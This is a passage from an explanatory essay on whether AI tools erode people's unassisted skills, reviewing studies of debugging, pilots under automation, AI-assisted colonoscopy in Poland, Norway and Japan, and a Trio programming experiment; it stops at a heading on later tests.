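# How AI tools can erode unassisted skill and tacit knowledge, and why it matters

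## Skill, routine work and what AI now takes over

People who hand a task to a machine stop practising it, and some of them later find that they can no longer do it well alone. Pilots, accountants and drivers with satellite navigation had versions of this problem before AI systems could write software or read medical images, and AI extends it to more kinds of work. The central term in this section is unassisted skill, which means what a person can do without the tool. This skill can decline even as the person gets more done with the tool. For example, a programmer with an AI assistant can finish more work each month while becoming less able to do any of it by hand. People who work with these tools disagree about whether that matters.

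### What debugging by hand yields

Debugging means finding out why a program misbehaves and fixing it. Much of it is routine, meaning recurring technical work, such as fixing a common error, that a practised worker does without novel insight. In *A Grounded Theory of Debugging in Professional Software Engineering Practice*, Li and Coblenz (2026) watched seven professional developers debug code and studied recordings of five more who livestream their work, covering 17 tasks and about 11 hours in all. A developer typically reproduces the fault, gathers evidence until they can explain it, writes a fix and then checks that it works. On average, developers spent 12% of their time reproducing the fault, 13% writing the fix and 18% checking it. They spent the other 57% on what Li and Coblenz call updating a mental model, which is a working picture of how the relevant parts of the program behave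 and what the developer still doesn't know about them.

One participant, a developer working on a healthcare application, suspected a fault in the code that fetched a patient's ID but could not be sure from reading it. The developer ran the program under a debugger, which pauses a program to show the data inside it, and traced the problem to a faulty text-matching pattern.

Programmers still have this picture of the program after they fix the bug. Another participant barely knew the program but quickly found the right file, because similar projects used the same naming convention. A third immediately recognised an error that had given a junior colleague trouble. Some of this knowledge is tacit, meaning that people show it in their work but have not put it into words, or cannot fully do so. In a study of its own staff, Anthropic (2025), which makes the AI model Claude, quotes an engineer on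 the reading you have to do to fix a hard bug. Much of that reading doesn't help with the bug, the engineer said, but "this entire time you're building a model of how the system works". The engineer added that this happens much less now, because Claude goes straight to the problem.

However, Li and Coblenz also found that developers try to learn only what they need to fix the bug. One developer, tracing a fault in an operating system, spent 52 minutes working out which past change had introduced it and never opened a file to read the code in full. Debugging by hand teaches people only parts of the system, and a dozen people is a small sample for judging how much they learn.

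*Programming by Chat* (2026), an analysis of 11,579 real sessions with AI assistants, found that developers rarely named a cause in the code when something failed. They typed messages such as "still not working" and left the diagnosis to the assistant. Developers in the other study spent more than half their time on that step. Developers can also ask the assistant to explain the code, and 42% of the staff Anthropic surveyed did so daily.

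### Kinds of loss

Skill atrophy is the decline of an ability through lack of practice. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes accountants who had relied on an automated system for more than a decade. By the time they lost access to it, they had forgotten how to do several routine parts of their job.

Failure to acquire a skill happens earlier, when a tool does the work that would have taught it to a beginner. For example, a new programmer who pastes every error message into an assistant from the first day never learns to trace a fault. Experienced people are also beginners whenever they meet something new. One Anthropic employee used to explore every setting of an unfamiliar tool but now asks AI how to use it, and says they have not developed the expertise.

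From here on, deskilling means the removal of skill from a job or a workforce, whether or not any one person's ability declines. In *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), the American writer Harry Braverman made the classic argument that managers separate the planning of work from its execution to make labour cheaper and easier to control. They take over knowledge that craft workers used to hold and leave those workers with simple operations. A machinist may still know how to cut metal by hand after their employer buys a computer-controlled lathe and has someone in an office program it, but the job no longer includes that work.

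A skill becomes obsolete when the work no longer requires it. Early programmers entered instructions by flipping physical switches, which hardly anyone has needed to do since. Obsolescence differs from atrophy, in which a person loses a skill through disuse, though the two are easily confused because they often occur together. A retired engineer may still remember perfectly how to use the switches, and a working engineer may lose an ability that the job still requires every week. Most of the argument over AI is about which current skills count as obsolete.

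Writers on medicine use the words differently. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* defines deskilling as the erosion of a capability already held, which is skill atrophy, and calls the failure to acquire a skill "never-skilling". It adds "mis-skilling", in which people learn the tool's mistakes. *Ontological deskilling* describes one group of medical accounts as treating deskilling as substitution followed by atrophy. A hospital can hand a task to software quickly, but whether its doctors then lose the ability, and how fast, needs separate evidence. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) also uses the word in the medical sense, citing Braverman's 1974 thesis to describe a decline in individuals' abilities, which it infers partly from how confident its participants felt.

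### Ability and performance

People who do worse without a tool may have lost an ability, or they may be trying less hard. The best-known field study leaves both possibilities open. It followed Polish doctors who examine the bowel with a camera and look for adenomas, a type of precancerous growth. Lenharo reports that they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations before an AI detector was introduced, and in 22.4% of examinations done without the detector in the three months afterwards. The doctors who ran the study suggest that exposure to such tools can leave clinicians "less motivated, less focused", which is a claim about effort, though many people have read the result as lost skill. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists reasons to doubt that skill fell at all. The study covered only 19 doctors, the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and secondary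 measures such as the number of adenomas per examination did not fall significantly.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tried to measure solving and giving up separately in randomised trials with 1,222 people recruited online. In the first trial, everyone worked through 12 fraction problems, some with an AI assistant that already had the answers. The experimenters then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. Anyone could skip a problem without penalty. People who had used the assistant solved 57% of the final problems and skipped 20%, while those who had worked alone solved 74% and skipped 11%.

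Liu and colleagues point out a flaw in that trial. They excluded people who got too few of the early problems right, but a weak participant with an AI assistant could pass by copying its answers. A second trial screened everyone without AI beforehand, and the gap in solving narrowed, with rates of 71% against 77%. The gap in skipping, 10% against 7%, was no longer statistically significant. A third trial, on reading comprehension, found larger gaps, with 76% against 89% for solving and 8% against 1% for skipping.

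Skipping explains only part of the difference in solving. Among the problems people attempted, the success rates were roughly 71% against 83% in the first trial and 79% against 83% in the second. But skip rates and success rates both reflect a mix of ability and effort. Someone who cannot do a problem is more likely to skip it, and someone who makes a half-hearted attempt will often get it wrong, especially when the pay is the same either way. People also seem unlikely to forget how to subtract fractions in 13 minutes. Those without AI had had more practice by the end, so the trials are better evidence of missed learning and reduced effort than of atrophy. How people used the assistant may matter as well. In the second trial, those who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who never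 had AI. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so their way of using it may not have caused the difference.

A doctor who has lost the ability to spot adenomas would need retraining, whereas one who has only become less attentive could recover as soon as there is a reason to concentrate. A trial that paid doctors for correct answers would help distinguish lost ability from reduced effort.

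### How much of the work AI does

The best figures are for software. By mid-2026, nine in ten professional developers used coding agents at work every week, and 68% used them every day, according to JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026). An agent is an AI system that writes, runs and corrects code by itself once given a goal. JetBrains, which sells programming tools, including AI ones, surveyed more than 15,000 developers. In JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026), the same developers estimated that agents had written about 47% of their previous month's code outright. They estimated that they had written 38% with some AI help and 27% entirely by hand. (The total exceeds 100% because JetBrains averaged the midpoints of broad answer bands.) One in five wrote nothing without AI. Senior developers were among the first to hand over the work, and about a quarter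 of them left more than 80% of their code to agents, a larger share than among juniors. Many of the developers with the most skill to lose are therefore among those who practise least.

Some large AI developers report higher shares. Google said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of its new code, up from 50% the previous fall, with engineers approving it. The EconoTimes article reporting this, *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*, cautions that nobody has measured the industry-wide share. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase.

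The same Anthropic article describes a case of diagnosis, a skill that counts of code barely measure. A routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of jobs, and an engineer gave Claude little more than access to the machines. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the obscure option responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic estimates that the work would normally have taken two to three days. During that time, an engineer would have been learning how the machines were set up.

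AI use is also rising in medicine, from a lower base. The share of American physicians who use AI several times a day rose from 10% in 2025 to 38% in March 2026, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Wolters Kluwer Health survey examines AI use and concerns among clinicians, patients*.

### Who worries, and about what

In that survey, the research firm Ipsos also asked 355 clinicians and 254 patients about deskilling. Wolters Kluwer's *Clinicians and patients are calling for greater oversight in healthcare AI use* reports that 77% of doctors and 70% of nurses were concerned. Lenharo describes them as worried about losing their own skills, which is probably too strong. Patients have no clinical skills to lose, yet 68% of them were also concerned, so the answers seem to reflect worry about the profession.

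A survey by the American Medical Association, a doctors' organisation, separates concern about doctors losing their skills from concern about trainees failing to acquire them. Fierce Healthcare's *AMA* reports that 88% of the physicians had some concern about skill loss from relying on AI, and that 70% worried about current students and trainees. Only 28% worried about themselves, rising to 35% among doctors early in their careers. Because the survey measured opinions, it can't show whether established doctors are right that their own skills are secure and that failure to acquire skills is the greater danger, or whether they are poor judges of their own decline.

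The evidence on software developers is mostly testimony. 404 Media's *Software developers say AI is rotting their brains* gathered complaints from people in the industry who would speak only anonymously, some of whom feared their employers. Technical AI research has paid little attention to the subject. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, searched the titles and abstracts of papers at leading AI conferences from 2022 to 2025 and found none on deskilling, although a keyword search will miss papers that use other terms.

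In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them, and it published the results that December. On average, respondents reported using Claude in about 60% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier, and 55% used it for debugging every day. But more than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of their work.

These are unusual workers, and the sample has further problems. About half the respondents answered an open call on internal message channels, and the rest came from 207 people whom the researchers contacted directly. The interviewers took the first 53 who responded, so people with strong views may be over-represented. Nobody answered anonymously, because the first item on the questionnaire, Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, is the respondent's name. Employees may therefore have been less candid about their employer's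 product. The questionnaire also contains nothing about losing skills, so the study's evidence on that subject comes from the interviews, which show what attitudes exist among the staff but not how common each one is.

Some interviewees worried mainly that relying on Claude would erode the knowledge they need to recognize its mistakes and use it safely. Anthropic calls this the paradox of supervision. One engineer cared much more about being able to oversee the work than about being able to do it alone. Another occasionally solves a problem by hand to stay sharp, even when they know Claude could do it.

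Others accepted the loss. One said they were "for sure atrophying" as a software engineer but were unconcerned, because "those skills could come back if they ever needed to". That may well be true of someone who learned to program before AI could do it, provided they have time to relearn, but a beginner has no earlier skill to recover. A senior colleague said that someone at the start of a career would need a lot of deliberate effort to keep improving.

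A third engineer rejected the idea of getting rusty because it assumes that programming will one day return to the way it was before capable AI, which this engineer did not expect. If that is right, hand coding is becoming obsolete, as the switches did, and little is lost beyond the satisfaction some people took in it, a loss that one programmer of 25 years described. But the prediction is only about writing code, and people may still need to understand a system after they have stopped writing it. In Anthropic's 2026 article, a member of staff described days when "everything breaks and I don't understand why". By then, another employee had gone about five months without writing any code.

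## How a practised skill fades when a tool does the work

An engineer who has written no code for five months may have lost some abilities and kept others. Programmers' accounts don't show which ones fade, but psychologists have studied unused skills in other kinds of work for more than a century, and their results give a rough idea of what to expect.

### What fades first

In 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer tested how long each of the abilities used in instrument flying lasts. They trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them flying for four months and tested them again. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) summarise the results in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. The pilots could still scan the instruments and work the controls, but they had become clearly worse at recalling the steps of a procedure, keeping track of which they had done, picturing where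 the aircraft was, calculating in their heads and recognising that something was wrong.

One likely reason is overlearning, which means continuing to practise after you can already do a task correctly. Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, describes a standard account in which learners first work out the rules with effort, then make fewer and fewer mistakes, and eventually perform with little attention. A pilot practises steering on every flight by making small corrections to the controls, but may hardly ever have to deal with a faulty altimeter. In 1992, Driskell and colleagues pooled the results of many experiments and found that overlearning improved retention moderately. But Tatel points out that most people never reach the effortless stage during training. Soldiers who assemble and strip a weapon until they can do it under pressure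 are an exception. Medical students are more typical. In one study that Tatel cites, only 5% of them could pass a test of first aid and basic life support two years after qualifying in it.

How fast a skill fades may also depend on the form of the task. Steering is continuous, so the pilot sees and corrects each error at once, and even a short flight contains a lot of repetition. A checklist is a fixed sequence, and someone who forgets a step may get no reminder. Early reviewers concluded that continuous skills last longer, but later results conflict. A 1998 meta-analysis by Arthur and colleagues, which pooled 189 results from 53 articles, found that performance fell more on continuous tasks (by 1.04 standard deviations) than on fixed sequences (by 0.71). Someone in the middle of a group who drops by one standard deviation ends up below about five-sixths of it. Arthur and colleagues suspected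 that continuous tasks fared worse because most of those in their sample were also mental ones. Wang (2010), in *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, pooled studies closer to workplace training and found that fixed sequences fade more, as the early reviewers had concluded. Tatel adds that continuous skills may only appear to last longer, because people get back into practice during the test.

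The evidence that mental skills fade more than physical ones is more consistent. Arthur and colleagues found that performance dropped by 1.15 standard deviations on mental tasks and 0.75 on physical ones. Wang found the least decay on physically demanding tasks that required very little thought.

Psychologists have two main explanations for why people forget a practised skill. The memory of the correct action may weaken without use, or newer habits may interfere with recalling it. If habits do interfere, a worker who spends a year doing the job with a tool could lose more skill than one who takes the year off, although experiments that test only disuse cannot show whether that happens.

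### How fast a skill fades

A retention curve shows how much of the benefit of training is left after a given time without practice. The share retained at time t is:

R(t) = (score at time t − score before training) ÷ (score at the end of training − score before training)

Someone who scored 20% before training, 80% straight after it and 50% some months later has kept half of the gain.

The largest set of measurements comes from Tatel and Ackerman (2025), in *Procedural skill retention and decay*, who pooled 1,344 results from 457 reports. On average, people who stopped using a skill lost half of their gain in accuracy after about 6.5 months and half of their gain in speed after about 13 months. On measures that mixed the two, it took about 11 months. In the earlier dissertation, Tatel found that the decline follows a roughly straight line. If h is the time it takes to lose half of the gain,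 a simplified version of the curve is R(t) = 1 − t ÷ 2h, which gives these values:

| Months without use | Accuracy retained | Speed retained |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 77% | 88% |
| 6 | 54% | 77% |
| 12 | 8% | 54% |

The line reaches zero after 13 months for accuracy and 26 months for speed, which fits Tatel's estimate that people lose their initial gains within one to two and a half years. It can't stay straight much beyond that, or people would end up worse than before training. Few measurements support the later part of the line, because most researchers retest people after days or weeks. In the 1998 meta-analysis, half of the results came from gaps of a week or less and only 2% from gaps of more than a year. Wang found that people lost almost nothing within a day and more after longer gaps, but saw no clear linear relationship between the length of the gap and the loss.

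The difference between accuracy and speed suggests that a rusty worker may still be quick but make more mistakes. Tatel advises caution because people can trade speed for accuracy, or the reverse. Someone who returns to a task after a year may choose to work faster or slower than before.

These percentages can't be applied directly to people who use AI. The studies cover tasks with a physical component, such as resuscitation, marksmanship and typing, so they don't cover work such as diagnosing a software fault. The rate of decline also varies by task. In Tatel's data, accuracy fell by about 0.16 standard deviations a month on artificial laboratory tasks but only about 0.05 on real-world ones. The headline figures describe skills that went unused, whereas most people who work with AI still do some of the task themselves. Occasional chances to practise cut the monthly decline in accuracy from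 about 0.08 standard deviations to 0.02, although the people who had those chances also showed a larger initial drop.

Many studies understate how much skill people lose during a break because they report an average over several attempts. People improve quickly over the first few attempts, so the average is better than the first result. In an emergency, the first attempt may be the only one that counts.

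### Savings in relearning

Another way to measure what remains is to time how long a person takes to learn the skill again. Savings in relearning are the share of the original learning time that they are spared:

savings = (first learning time − relearning time) ÷ first learning time

If a skill took 40 hours to learn and takes 10 hours to relearn, the savings are (40 − 10) ÷ 40, or 75%.

The earliest experimenters on skill loss used themselves as subjects. Tatel describes how Swift learned to type over 50 days, stopped for more than two years and then retrained for 11 days. If those 11 days fully restored the old level, relearning took 78% fewer days than learning. Another experimenter, Hill, learned to type over five months of daily practice and returned to it 25 and 50 years later, the second time aged over 80. In these early studies, people typically did worse at first than at the end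 of their training, but they relearned the skill in less time than it had taken to learn. A poor first attempt is therefore a weak measure of how much skill a person has kept.

The Anthropic engineer who expected lost skills to "come back" was relying on this effect, and the evidence supports that expectation up to a point. Even with high savings, though, relearning can take a long time. Ten hours is quick compared with 40, but too long for someone who needs the skill that afternoon. Studies of a few psychologists learning to type and juggle are also weak evidence about jobs whose tools change every year.

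### Pilots who watch the automation fly

Airline pilots are more like AI users, because automation does much of their work while they supervise it. Casner and colleagues tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a full simulator at NASA. They averaged nearly 18,000 hours of flying time, including 623 in the past year. All had learned to fly by hand using only the basic instruments, but just two still practised this even occasionally. None practised navigating by radio beacon, which the aircraft's flight computer had made unnecessary.

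The pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact. During the arrival, with the autopilot off and no guidance on how to move the controls, they strayed off course on one of 48 assignments. They missed the assigned speed by more than 10 knots on seven, compared with four when the autopilot was on, and missed the assigned altitude on five, compared with one. They did worst when they had to abandon a landing and climb away, which happens fast. In one of the two hand-flown versions of that exercise, they missed 12 of 32 speed assignments.

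Casner and colleagues then took away the flight computer. All but one of the pilots could still tune a radio beacon, and all but one could fly to it. But seven of the 16 later misjudged when to give up the landing, six then flew the wrong heading, and three descended below the minimum safe altitude. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant error. The pilots still knew how to work the equipment, but they went wrong when they failed to check the chart, work out where they were and decide what to do next, all of which the computer normally does for them.

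In the last part of the test, the researchers secretly disabled the warnings that report instrument failures and then made instruments fail. When the altimeter failed, every pilot remarked that something was odd, but five did not compare it with the other altimeters, and all five drifted off their altitude. When every airspeed reading went wrong at once, 15 of the 16 pilots followed the false readings until the stall warning went off. Half of the pilots resolved the problem after no more than two stall warnings, while the other half had between four and 13. Those who said they practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings in their regular training did no better, possibly because airlines rehearse the same few failures.

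The researchers also asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. With the autopilot on, the pilots were thinking about something unrelated to the flight 20% of the time, compared with 7% when they flew by hand on the basic instruments. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who mentally follow what the automation is doing keep their skills, while those whose thoughts drift lose them. That is plausible, but an inattentive pilot might do badly on both measures without having forgotten anything.

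The study's larger gap is that nobody had tested these pilots before they came to rely on automation, so it shows what they could and could not do in 2014 but not how far they had declined. The main reason to read the results as decay is that the 1971 experiment, which tested pilots after a known period of disuse, found the same split between hand-eye and thinking skills.

### The fall in detection in Poland

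Unlike the pilot study, research on colonoscopy can draw on results from before AI arrived, because clinics routinely record what doctors find. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) is the Polish study that started the argument. Four centres introduced an AI detector in late 2021, and doctors then worked with it on some days and without it on others, as the system switched on or off automatically. The researchers compared 795 unassisted examinations from the three months before the introduction with 648 from the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the introduction, while doctors were getting used to the system.

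The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 28 years of experience on average. Their adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the fall, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

Men made up 45% of the later patients and 38% of the earlier ones. Doctors found adenomas in 30% of men and 23% of women, so this change should have raised the detection rate by about half a percentage point. The later patients were also slightly younger, with a median age of 59 rather than 62, which should have lowered the rate. Doctors found adenomas in 36% of patients aged 60 or over and only 15% of younger ones. To explain the whole fall, the share of patients aged 60 or over would have had to drop by nearly 30 percentage points, and a three-year difference in median age suggests a much smaller drop.

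After adjusting for both differences, Budzyń and colleagues still found an odds ratio of 0.69, with a confidence interval of 0.53 to 0.89. An odds ratio of 1 would mean no change, so the odds of finding an adenoma were about 31% lower after AI was introduced. They also argue that the later patients received more sedation, which usually raises detection, but sedation made no significant difference in their data.

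Unmeasured differences are harder to rule out. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more people from their waiting lists. The number of diagnostic examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Patients from the waiting list may have had fewer adenomas for reasons other than age or sex, and the reason for the examination was unknown in 37% of cases. Doctors may also have hurried, although they had less screening to do. Zhou (2025), a gastroenterologist at Stanford, points out in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that the study has no withdrawal times, meaning how long doctors took to draw the camera back out. Doctors do most of their searching during withdrawal, so these times would have revealed any rushing. Zhou also notes that detection was low throughout compared with the American target of 35%, so the result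 may not apply to doctors who start from a higher level.

The headline comparison leaves out the examinations done with AI. In the months after the system arrived, doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% when they worked without AI before it arrived. This could be because fewer of the later patients had adenomas, or because the doctors' own searching got worse and the AI only partly made up for it. The difference may also be due to chance.

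The fall in detection was also uneven. The five female doctors' rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a drop small enough to be due to chance. The centre with the highest starting rate, 39.7%, dropped by 12 percentage points. Groups that start unusually high tend to drift back towards the average, and Budzyń and colleagues accept that this may have happened at the high-scoring centres. That could explain why those centres fell furthest, but it is a weaker explanation for the fall across all four centres.

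Critics have emphasised the secondary results, which *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* calls difficult to reconcile with a real loss of skill. This objection is weak for the number of adenomas per examination, which fell from 0.54 to 0.43. That drop of about 20% just missed statistical significance, but it is almost the same proportion as the drop in the detection rate.

The objection is stronger for advanced adenomas, the larger or more abnormal growths that are more likely to turn into cancer. Doctors found about six per 100 examinations in both periods, but they found so few in total that the data are compatible with a rise or fall of nearly half. Large growths are also easier to see, so a doctor who had become slightly worse at searching would probably miss small ones first.

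Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the fall, if real, may have exaggerated the benefits that earlier trials of AI in colonoscopy reported. When the same doctors work with and without AI, the AI will look more useful if it has made them worse at working without it. Zhou replies that you would first need to look closely at each trial, including whether the doctors in the comparison group had used AI at all.

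### Results from Norway and Japan

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The six experienced doctors, who had each already done more than 1,000 colonoscopies, found at least one polyp of 5 mm or larger in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. The rate for the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. After adjustment for differences between patients, their final rate was no better than their initial one. Pedersen and colleagues concluded that using AI had neither improved nor damaged the doctors' unassisted performance.

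The experienced Norwegian group is the closest comparison with the Polish doctors. Their odds ratio, after AI compared with before, was 0.93, with a confidence interval of 0.76 to 1.12. Applying that interval to the odds at the starting rate of 28.3% gives a range from a fall to 23% to a rise to about 31%. The central Polish estimate of 0.69 lies just below the interval, so the study is evidence against a fall that large, but it is compatible with one nearly as large.

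The small drop may reflect a change in the mix of patients rather than a loss of skill. Patients who come back for routine checks after earlier polyps or cancer are much more likely than others to have new polyps, and their share of the experienced doctors' examinations fell from 11.4% to 8.0%. That change alone could account for most of the one-point difference.

On the other hand, the study could easily have missed a real decline. It counted only polyps of at least 5 mm, with doctors estimating the size by eye. If the Polish doctors were mainly missing tiny adenomas, which would fit the steady number of advanced ones, this measure would miss most of the loss. The experienced Norwegian doctors may also never have come to depend on the AI, since it gave them no measurable benefit and some doctors found its sound alerts disturbing.

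Averaging could also hide a temporary decline, as Tatel describes. The experienced doctors each did about 174 examinations after the AI was gone, so if they had struggled for the first 20 and then recovered, the average would barely change. Pedersen and colleagues suggest a similar reason why their result differs from the Polish one. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so a temporary effect could have worn off.

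*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) studied a setting more like the Polish one. One centre in Japan installed AI in half of its examination rooms, and its doctors worked in both kinds of room for three years. Among 4,712 patients, matched to make the two groups similar, detection without AI did not decline. Doctors who had started with detection rates of at least 25% even improved. This is the best evidence that long exposure need not do harm. But as Pedersen and colleagues point out, doctors may get better or worse over three years for other reasons, and ordinary improvement could hide a modest loss.

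Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, noticed that doctors in the Japanese study had found more invasive cancers and large adenomas in the rooms without AI. They suggest that AI distracts doctors by drawing their attention to trivial growths. Okumura's group answered in *Reply to Henry and East* that the numbers were small, with 31 cancers found without AI and 16 with it. The cancers also averaged about 2 cm across, and AI mainly helps with smaller, subtler growths. The group thinks it more likely that the patients differed in ways the matching had missed. That would make any comparison between rooms with and without AI less reliable, but it matters less for the claim that doctors did not lose skill, which rests on the trend over time in the rooms without AI.

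### Lost ability or lower attention

Even if the Polish fall was real, three months is a short time for doctors with decades of experience to forget how to find adenomas. They also kept practising without the AI, doing 648 diagnostic examinations without it after it arrived, compared with 795 in the three months before. Disuse is therefore unlikely to explain the fall. Budzyń and colleagues favour reduced motivation and focus as the explanation.

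A change of habit is another possibility. In an eye-tracking experiment, Troya and colleagues found that people's eyes travelled less across the image when AI was marking polyps. If doctors get used to waiting for a marker, they may search less widely when working without AI. This could happen even if they still know what an adenoma looks like and are trying as hard as ever. So far this is a guess, because the experiment compared viewing with and without AI but did not test whether the narrower gaze persists after people have used AI for months.

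Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) interpret the Polish study more favourably in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They argue that doctors who can rely on AI to spot polyps may put less effort into constant watching and more into exposing the whole bowel wall and judging which growths matter. They call this skill reallocation and say the study shows it already happening. The study does not show this, because nobody recorded where the doctors directed their attention. If they had become better at finding the growths that matter, you would also expect them to find more advanced adenomas, but they did not.

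In a published reply to this and other letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori fairly described their work as "hypothesis-generating" and called for rigorous trials to establish whether the effect is real. Sánchez (2026) similarly concludes in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, that the evidence does not establish how large or lasting such effects are. Given the Norwegian and Japanese results as well, a large and permanent loss of skill among experienced doctors looks unlikely, but a smaller or temporary drop in performance remains quite possible.

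The speed of recovery would help distinguish these explanations. A lapse in attention could end at once, whereas a lost ability should return gradually, though faster than it was first learned. A doctor who has picked up a bad searching habit may need someone to point it out. Researchers could show doctors recordings that contain known adenomas, tell them that no AI is running and track their eyes. Pedersen and colleagues could also use their existing data to plot each doctor's first few dozen examinations after the AI was removed, instead of averaging the whole period, and see whether detection dipped before it recovered.

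## What beginners fail to learn when AI does the task

Unlike the Polish doctors, who had practiced unassisted for decades before they began using the AI detector, beginners have no unassisted experience. How much they fail to learn depends on what the task would have taught them and on what they do while the tool works.

### How doing a task teaches it

Psychologists distinguish performance, how well someone does during practice, from learning, what they can still do later and in different conditions. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) describes a well-known finding that the two can diverge. Practice that feels harder, because people have to recall things and correct their own mistakes, often produces more lasting learning than easier practice. A tool that makes work easier could therefore improve performance while reducing learning.

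People learn things from errors that they wouldn't learn from seeing correct answers. For example, Trio is a Python library (a package of ready-made code) that helps programs do several jobs at once. Some of its functions have to wait, such as for data to arrive, and programmers must put the word "await" in front of them. If a beginner forgets, Python prints a warning. To get rid of it, they have to learn that calling such a function only prepares the job and doesn't run it. If an AI assistant writes the line correctly, the beginner no longer has this reason to find that out.

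Learners often retain information longer when they have to generate or recall it, according to research cited in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (Bergh and Vassar, 2026). Someone who has AI write their second Trio function only has to judge whether it looks right, while writing it unaided would make them recall how the first one worked.

People also learn from what they read while looking for an answer, as the engineer at Anthropic said of debugging. It is hard to measure how much they lose by skipping this reading, because a quiz about the task would not cover most of what the reading teaches.

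### The Trio experiment

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports the best-known experiment on failure to acquire a skill. Shen and Tamkin recruited 52 programmers who wrote Python at least once a week but had never used the Trio library. Everyone had 35 minutes to use Trio to write a timer that runs alongside other functions and a function that retrieves records even when some are missing. All of them had instructions, examples and web search, and half also had a chat assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that could see their code and write a complete solution. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI. They knew the quiz was coming, but Shen and Tamkin had told them to work as fast as they could and paid everyone the same $150.

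In its summary of the study, Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports average scores of 50% with AI and 67% without. In the paper, the difference is 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.01) and equal to about 0.74 standard deviations. It had been 1.7 standard deviations in a pilot with 20 people, so its true size is uncertain.

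The programmers with AI finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could be due to chance. Some of them spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. The assistant did help people finish. Everyone who had it completed both tasks, while four of the 26 without it ran out of time on the second.

The largest gap in scores was on debugging questions and the smallest was on reading code. The median programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for those with AI, who also met far fewer of the errors specific to Trio. Shen and Tamkin think the first group learned to debug by fixing those errors. That seems likely, but the experiment didn't vary errors separately from other differences, such as the extra time people without AI spent writing code. Shen and Tamkin also hadn't planned the breakdown by question type in advance.

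Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, yet more than half had been coding for at least seven years. Programmers without AI scored higher at every level of experience.

### Six ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings of the people with AI and sorted 24 of them into six patterns.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time (minutes) |
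|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for code and pasted it in | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |
| Got code first, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |

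Users in the first three patterns scored 33% on average, and those in the last three scored 69%. The programmers who had no AI also scored about 69%, so half of the AI users apparently lost nothing.

In those last three patterns, people asked for explanations and used them. The seven who asked only about concepts ran into many errors and fixed them on their own. The two who got the code first skipped most of the writing but had the highest scores, which suggests that you can learn a library by asking questions about finished code, though two people are far too few to establish it. Typing out the assistant's code by hand, which takes time but doesn't require understanding it, made no noticeable difference compared with pasting it.

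People who kept asking the assistant to fix their code were the slowest and learned the least. One explanation is that you learn little from an error unless you work out its cause. Another is that they were already struggling, so they asked for more help. Nobody assigned people to these patterns of use, and Anthropic says the analysis does not show that the patterns caused the scores.

The fraction trials by Liu and colleagues show that such comparisons can mislead. In the second trial, 37 people had access to the AI assistant but said they had not used it. They solved 89% of the final problems, compared with 77% for the group that never had access. Both groups had practised without AI, so the 12-point difference probably reflects the kind of person who chooses not to use the assistant. The two groups had scored similarly on a short pretest, so a pretest can miss this kind of difference.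 Differences between people may also explain some of the gap between the better and worse patterns in the Trio study.

### Later tests, including one with an agent

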